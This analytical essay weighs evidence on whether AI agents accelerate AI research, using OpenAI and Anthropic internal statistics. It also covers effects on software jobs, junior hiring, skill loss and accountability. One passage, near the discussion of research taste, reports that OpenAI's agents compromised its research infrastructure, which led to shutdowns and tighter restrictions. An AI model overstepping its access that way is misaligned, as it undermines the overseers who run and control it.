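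The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, between March and October, the share of tasks agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. Some of the figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian account of the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

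| Kind of work | Part of the project | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Engineering | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Mostly engineering | 72% |
| Communicating findings and decisions | All parts | 69% |
| Analysis | Interpreting | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Engineering | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Engineering | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | Designing and engineering | 29% |
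| Writing code for running finished models | Engineering | 25% |

Agents did better at analysis than at several kinds of coding, which is surprising. This may be because failed code is easy to recognise, while a plausible but mistaken analysis may be counted as a success. Researchers may also have given agents easier analysis tasks than engineering tasks. Unless tasks in different rows were equally difficult, the table can't show which parts of research are hardest for agents.

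OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose researchers had given agents 20 monitoring tasks and 80 tasks of writing code for finished models. At the rates in the table, agents would complete 36% of them. If researchers later gave them 50 of each, the rate would rise to 52% even though the agents had not improved. Changes in delegation can also lower the rate, because researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder work.

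Researchers gave the agents more work over time. In May, agents worked the equivalent of half an eight-hour day per researcher per day. In October, they worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days, and by then more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. Some of this work replaced help from colleagues, since by September an internal channel for technical questions had become quieter and one team had stopped holding office hours.

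OpenAI also asked staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If a team's output were proportional to its size, this would mean six people with agents produce at least as much as ten without them, an uplift of about 1.7. If output grew only with the square root of team size, because people get in each other's way, the uplift would be 1.3. The question was hypothetical, but both figures are far below Anthropic's self-reported twelvefold uplift.

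### Sixteen minutes or two hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads the same data as a sign that AI is much weaker than the benchmarks imply. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. Based on the benchmarks, he would have expected tasks 33 and 41 times longer, or about nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google.

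Naam's figure for OpenAI includes an adjustment in the agents' favour, because some requests are ambiguous or impossible and tools sometimes fail through no fault of the agent. Such failures matter a great deal at high success rates. If a tenth of the requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a fifth were impossible, even a nearly perfect agent would fall short of 80% at every task length. Naam says that the uncertainty about these failures does not change his main conclusions.

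The choice of 80% also has a large effect, according to a rough calculation from OpenAI's four published percentages. The calculation uses the kind of curve that METR fits and places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
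| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% success horizon on OpenAI's real work doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. The slow growth at 80% supports Naam's observation that this horizon rises far more slowly than forecasts imply. Together, though, the two results don't show that agents are barely improving at real work in general.

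The estimate of the 80% horizon is fragile because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. If agents had finished 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted curve would be steeper and the implied 80% horizon would rise to 24 minutes, even though the agents had done slightly worse. OpenAI's charts also cover shorter tasks, so they are a firmer basis than these four numbers, but any 80% horizon will depend heavily on how often agents fail at easy requests and why.

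### How unreliable agents can double a researcher's speed

Agents could nearly double the pace of research, as METR found, even if they can reliably finish only a quarter of an hour's work, as Naam's short horizons suggest. This is because a researcher who directs agents doesn't need them to be reliable on their own.

Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take six hours by hand, 600 hours in total. For each task, a researcher spends 50 minutes writing the request and checking the result. The agent succeeds alone on 35 tasks, the rate OpenAI reported for October. Another 40 succeed after an hour of correction, and a person does the remaining 25 by hand. The team then spends 83 hours on requests and checks, 40 on corrections and 150 on manual work, for a total of 273 hours. It works 2.2 times as fast, even though the agent fails most tasks when left alone.

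Without corrections, somebody would have to do all 65 failed tasks by hand, bringing the total to 473 hours and making the team only 1.3 times as fast. In this example, compensatory steering produces most of the gain. The proportions fit OpenAI's September finding, since 40 of the 75 successful tasks needed an intervention. But the figure of one hour per correction is invented, and OpenAI's count of interventions doesn't distinguish between researchers repairing a mistake and changing their minds about what to do.

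So AI can greatly speed up researchers' work even if it can complete only short tasks unaided. It is less clear that such AI could make *progress* 1.7 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. If progress depends equally on researchers' work and computing power, rising with the square root of each, researchers would have to become about 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast without more computing power. The 1.7-fold uplift implied by the OpenAI survey would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Agents may also help researchers use computing power better, by stopping hopeless runs early or making code more efficient, which would bring the figures closer.

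The two sets of data also come from different companies. OpenAI's own capability index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while Epoch AI measured 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is less than 1.2 times Epoch AI's, far below Anthropic's ratio of 1.9, though the OpenAI and Epoch AI indexes use different benchmarks. OpenAI's annual figure also includes many months before its researchers began to rely heavily on agents. If agents speed up progress as much as METR thinks, the effect should appear in the models that OpenAI trains in 2027.

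### Money, staff and a slow start

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, and they leave open how much is due to AI.

METR's statement about training compute does not refute the economists. Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, bought better data or run more experiments, and any of these might have sped up progress while spending on training grew at its usual rate. METR acknowledges such causes, but too much of the evidence is missing for readers to compare its estimate of their size with the economists'.

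Spending and AI also partly overlap as explanations. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at the company's list prices, up from $1,500 in September. Over 250 working days, the October rate would come to about $600,000. An economist might count this as higher spending and METR as help from AI, and both would be right. Determining how much AI contributed would require knowing what the company would have achieved by spending the same money on people or experiments.

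Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges. Naam thinks that much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. If its models gained 10 points a year at first but would have gained 13 under normal conditions, a later rate of 19 would be an acceleration of about 1.5 times rather than 1.9 times. But METR warns that its estimate would be too low if automating more research tasks is already adding to the pace.

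The index also covers only tasks whose results are easy to verify. Models that improve twice as fast on these tasks may not improve twice as fast at choosing questions or interpreting results, so the finding provides the least evidence about the parts of research where people claim an advantage.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. As Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) explains, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude does not have to decide what to do for the task to count. All the work Anthropic measured had some human involvement.

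The 26% of work that Claude leads can't by itself explain the acceleration. If that share refers to working time, the remaining 74% would limit the speed-up to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, even if the work Claude leads took people no time. Any further gain must come from AI's help with work that people lead, or from inputs other than AI. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI assistance.

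Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours quoted by thezvi, extrapolates Anthropic's data on the automation of its research. He expects Claude to lead internal research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The first milestone doesn't imply the second, because Claude could lead every task in Anthropic's sense while people still chose all the questions, wrote all the high-level requests and supervised the results. To find out whether people had become unnecessary, Anthropic would also have to measure how often people's choices and corrections improved the outcome.

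### Who has the ideas

OpenAI's November report contains some direct evidence on research taste. The company asked researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models had come from. Those who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, said that every central idea had come from people and that models had only helped to implement them.

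Two months later, pretraining researchers working on GPT-6.2 Astra described some ideas as joint work with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

These are recollections, and it is hard to divide the credit for an idea that emerges in conversation. Researchers may overrate their own part, or credit Codex with an insight it produced only because they asked a good question. Even so, Codex's contribution grew between two models released in quick succession, in a part of research where people had said AI was weak.

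OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people must review closely before basing a large experiment on it. One pretraining researcher believed he was currently better at recognising good ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

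Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division in case studies of complete research projects. The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results. These researchers knew their subjects well and could notice faults that no test would catch, though they may also have favoured their own approach. A few cases can't show how often experts would reject such work, but they matter to the steering argument because they show that agents can finish all the programming in a project and still not produce research that an expert accepts.

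OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text its agents produced. That share doesn't show how much the agents influence researchers' plans, because a decision about what to study can be very short. If an agent writes 20,000 lines of code and then recommends dropping the project in one sentence, almost all its output is engineering, but the recommendation may matter more.

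A company could test research taste more directly. Before any experiments were run, researchers and a model would separately predict which of 100 proposals would work. The company would then run a random selection of the proposals, including some that both had rejected, and compare the predictions with the results. This would be expensive because many of the experiments would fail, but otherwise the company would not find out which rejected ideas were good. If the model's predictions were better, skill would no longer be a reason for people to choose the experiments.

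AI may replace human assistants in research before it replaces the people who direct the research. In another OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. They were comparing two ways of getting help with their own projects, so their answers don't show that the model could choose those projects.

People would still have to make some research choices even if a model had perfect taste. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system, paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and resumed other work under tighter restrictions. In August, after early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, it imposed further limits, and the computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week.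 Researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. A better AI researcher could have more accurately estimated the risks of continuing, but OpenAI would still have had to decide how much risk to accept for faster progress.

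## Software jobs and the skills that direction needs

Directing coding agents could be important work that employs few people, just as a handful of people can make a major decision about how much risk a company accepts in one afternoon. The number of people who direct agents for a living depends on how much work each of them can direct and how much more software customers want once it gets cheaper.

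### How much software people want

Suppose 300 engineers produce all the software that a group of customers buys. If agents let each engineer produce three times as much, 100 engineers could make the same amount. All 300 keep their jobs only if customers want three times as much software. If demand only doubles, there is work for 200, so employment falls by a third, even though each remaining engineer is worth more to the employer.

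Economists measure how strongly demand responds to price by its elasticity, *ε*. If output per engineer rises by a factor *a* and the price falls to 1/*a* of its previous level, demand rises by a factor *a*^*ε* and employment changes by a factor *a*^(*ε* − 1). Employment stays the same when *ε* is 1. In the example, where demand doubles, *ε* is about 0.63. If *ε* were 1.5, demand would rise 5.2 times and employment would grow by 73%.

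In practice the price falls less than this, because engineers' pay is only part of it. If pay makes up 60% of the price and other costs stay the same, tripled productivity cuts the price by 40%, not counting the cost of the agents. For demand to triple after that cut, *ε* would have to be about 2.2.

Better models also let one person direct more agents. An engineer who gives 30 minutes of attention to each four-hour agent task can keep eight agents busy. If a new model cuts that to ten minutes, the same engineer can run 24. The engineer's attention may be the most valuable part of the process, but the company now needs only a third as much of it per task.

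Bessen (2026) argues in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* that demand for software has grown faster than productivity for decades. Real output per American developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, but total output rose faster, so the number of developers grew. From 2022 to 2025, productivity grew by 6.0% a year, up from 3.9% before ChatGPT. Bessen puts output growth at about 9.3% a year, which would imply about 3% more developers annually. His count of developers rose faster than that, by more than 400,000 since 2022, to 2.5 million in February 2026. The figures therefore don't match exactly, and he calls the evidence preliminary.

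He also describes how such growth can end. Machines removed most of the labour from making cloth in the 19th century, but textile employment still rose for over a century because people bought so much more cloth as it got cheaper. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer increased demand much. Demirer's finding that more new apps did not increase total app use could be an early sign of something similar, though it covers only four marketplaces and leaves out software that companies write for themselves.

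### Programmers of all ages

Total employment of programmers has kept growing, but more slowly. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) tracks American occupations in which programming is an important skill, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. It reports that annual growth is "about 3 percent lower" than before ChatGPT. This probably means 3 percentage points, since the paper calls the slowdown sharp.

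Crane and Soto found that slow growth in the industries that employ coders does not explain the slowdown in coding jobs. They calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had kept the same share of each industry's workforce. If software contractors took on 2% more staff in a year but no more coders, for example, something must have affected coders in particular. That leaves a shock specific to coding at around the end of 2022. AI is only one possible cause, because the models of that time were poor programmers.

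More recent figures look better for software developers. *What is really happening to jobs*, a summary of the evidence from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, notes that job postings for developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026. AI agents became dependable during that year, so this growth is hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand for programmers.

A lack of layoffs would be weaker evidence. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* argues that a company that fires engineers loses the knowledge it needs to operate AI well, has to pay severance, and damages morale. It can get the same reduction by not replacing people who leave. If 15% of the staff leave each year, a company that stops hiring will be a third smaller after about two and a half years, and the people most affected will be those who have not yet been hired.

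### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms until June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from less hiring, since those in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to lose or leave them.

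The 19% figure covers the most exposed occupations, which include accountants, receptionists and customer service staff as well as programmers. The result hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations. They also report that employment of young software developers has declined substantially. Base pay for those who remained grew somewhat faster than it did for older developers, perhaps because companies had cut back on hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

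Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these findings are descriptive and do not prove that AI is the cause. Young workers in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed group, but only 9 points after adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have a degree. That adjustment may remove the pandemic's effect on students' education, or it may remove part of AI's effect, since models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The firms in the payroll data are also not typical. Up to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national survey, although the two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services.

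### The case for remote work

Remote work became common shortly before language models did, and in many of the same jobs. The Irish Times' *What if remote working not AI is to blame* (2026) explains why remote work would hurt beginners most. They need more supervision than experienced staff, and they learn by watching senior colleagues, which is harder from home.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this idea on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four English-speaking countries. They compared occupations well above average in exposure to AI with those well below average, and did the same for remote work. Each kind of exposure alone predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of juniors among new hires by 2025. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was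 often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing supports them. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), also found that companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in recent graduates' unemployment.

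Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach a different result with their payroll data. Adjusting for remote work only narrows the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 18 points to 15. The gap also appears in jobs that people rarely do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and advertisements instead of payroll records. SIEPR notes that with added controls, the decline in the payroll data becomes noticeable only in 2024, when models could do much more.

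Comparisons between occupations may be unable to settle this dispute for programmers. Bank tellers are exposed to AI but work on site, which helps to separate the two explanations. Programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI and is also easy to do from home, so both explanations predict fewer junior programmers. A better test would compare similar software teams that adopted agents at different times but had the same rules about working in the office.

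### No spike in graduate unemployment

AI does not seem to have shut graduates out of work altogether in the summer of 2026, when the first class to look for jobs since agents became dependable left college. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate from June to August was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων*. Summer averages since 2022 have ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added almost two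 percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. There was some sign of a link with remote work.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) also analyses this survey, covering office and professional occupations up to 2025. Among people in the labour force, the chance of having a job changed by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more for entry-age workers in occupations suited to AI than for comparable workers.

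These results and the payroll study can both be right. Suppose 1,000 graduates would have become programmers, but companies hire only 800, and the other 200 find work in shops and hospitals. The number of young programmers is then 20% lower, but graduate unemployment hasn't changed. Fairlie and Wu also found no significant increase in unemployment in occupations such as programming. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never found work as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. An effect of half a point would also be hard to see, because the summer rate already moves by a point or more between years.

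Young people have clearly become scarcer in jobs exposed to AI at the firms in ADP's data. Whether AI caused this is much less certain, and no study shows that AI has left graduates as a group without work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

If companies hire fewer junior engineers, they may run short of people able to direct agents. The engineers who now catch agents' mistakes mostly learned to recognise them by writing code, breaking it and repairing it, and juniors would get less of that practice if agents did the work.

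The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary operation, because something has already gone wrong. But people lose skills they don't practise, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. The first operators of an automated plant could draw on their experience of running it by hand, but Bainbridge warned that their successors would lack that experience. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

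Software fits this description quite well. The engineer called in to repair the shop's invoices will face a fault that several agents have already failed to find. If she has only ever approved agents' changes, it may be the first hard fault she has traced herself. Unlike the operator of a chemical plant, she can usually restore yesterday's version and take her time, and an agent can explain the code to her while she works, though its explanation may contain the same misunderstanding as its repair.

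Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. Simulators are of limited use for unforeseen faults. Software companies could provide both kinds of practice cheaply, because they have records of thousands of old bugs that a beginner could try to fix without help.

### Learning a library with and without AI

The most direct evidence on programmers comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, who did the work at Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors. Programmers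 with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Participants who let the assistant write the code or fix their errors typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, scored 65% or more. Participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have both asked better questions and learned more.

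The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the experiment can't show what a year of work with agents does to a beginner. The quiz tested knowledge of a library, which is different from judging whether a design will cause trouble in three years. The participants used a chat assistant that answered questions, and an agent that does the whole task would give them even less reason to think about the code.

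Kent Beck, who created the development method Extreme Programming, expects the opposite effect at well-run companies. In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better* (2025), he treats a junior as an investment that loses money until their work is worth more than they cost. AI can shorten that period, because beginners can compare several working solutions in the hours they used to spend finding out which function to call. Fewer juniors then leave before they have repaid the investment. If 20% leave each year, 36% are gone after two years but only 15% after nine months.

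Beck argues from experience and has no comparison group, but his advice agrees with the experiment. He wants companies to manage juniors for learning, and the participants who used AI to understand the code did well. A company that rewards juniors for the number of changes they merge encourages them to do what the lowest scorers did.

Other experiments often find that AI helps beginners most, but these measure what people produce with the tool, not what they have learned. In one study that SIEPR summarises, less skilled Kenyan entrepreneurs who received an AI adviser earned less than similar entrepreneurs without one, because they followed generic advice that did not suit their businesses. More successful entrepreneurs picked out the suggestions that fitted. A beginner who directs agents needs similar judgement to notice when a plausible design is wrong for the project.

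### Who pays for the training

Agents also take over the routine work that used to offset the cost of training junior developers. Suppose a junior costs a company $120,000 in the first year and does routine coding worth $90,000, so the net cost of training is $30,000. If agents can do the same coding for $10,000, hiring the junior saves the company only that amount, and the net cost of training rises to $110,000. Faster learning makes up for this only if the junior soon does work that agents can't.

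A company that would benefit from having more experienced engineers may still prefer that its competitors train them. If every company reasons this way, the shortage appears years later, when current experts retire or change careers. The payroll data give some reason to take this risk seriously. In occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice, employment of mid-career and senior workers has grown faster, so employers still seem to want experienced people.

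Whether a shortage would matter depends on how good agents are by then. An engineer hired in 2027 may need until the mid-2030s to become an expert. If the forecasts of automated coding before 2030 are right, much of that training will come too late to be useful. If they are wrong, companies that stopped training juniors may need about eight years to develop new experts. That delay is a good argument for hiring some juniors, even at companies that expect agents to improve quickly.

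### Which roles gain

The jobs that gain value depend on which part of direction remains.

| Outcome | Who gains | Who loses | Use of having written code by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps persist | Engineers who know a system well, and people who design its tests | Programmers who work from clear instructions | High |
| Gaps close, but people set the goals | People who know what users need, whatever their profession | Engineers who mainly catch agents' mistakes | Low, except as general knowledge |
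| Companies delegate the goals too | Owners, and people who must answer for results | Product managers as well as engineers | Very low |

If gaps persist, the number of engineers who gain depends on demand. A company with one expert on each of ten projects needs ten experts. As the gaps narrow, one expert may be able to cover three projects, and the company will then employ fewer experts unless it starts many more projects.

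If the gaps close, demand for software could grow enormously without creating software jobs. A dentist who can describe the booking system she wants could have an agent build it and change it every month, without ever hiring a programmer. Her direction would be valuable, but it would be part of her work as a dentist, not a new software job. Engineers would keep an advantage mainly in building tools for other engineers.

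Delegating goals to AI agents would remove many of these roles as well. The shop's owner may still want to approve her agents' choices, but she would be looking after her own business, so nobody would need to pay her for it.

These outcomes may occur side by side. A company could let agents decide what to test on a web page while engineers still supervise every change to its payment system.

### Answering for the result

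Some roles exist because somebody must be responsible, whether or not that person is better than the AI. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay compensation.

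Even an agent that makes half as many mistakes as the best engineer could delete a shop's customer records. The customers can't sue the model or take away its licence, so they need a company that can compensate them. The company's owner needs someone who has the authority to stop the next release, and who will have to explain the failure and may lose their job over it. A company could therefore require a named person to approve risky changes, even if that person rarely improves them.

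This reason for human roles doesn't determine how many people a company needs. An airline's chief executive is responsible for thousands of flights without flying any of them, and one manager could likewise be responsible for the work of a thousand agents. If the law only requires a company to pay for damage, the company may buy insurance and employ no extra engineers. A rule that a qualified person must examine each important decision would create far more work for people. The European Union's AI Act is a step toward such a rule. It requires companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement doesn't generally cover coding agents, but a similar one for software would again raise the question of how those people would become competent.

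Responsibility without that competence can also trap the person who accepts it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An engineer who has to approve hundreds of changes a day lets the company name a responsible person for each one, but can prevent very few of the failures.
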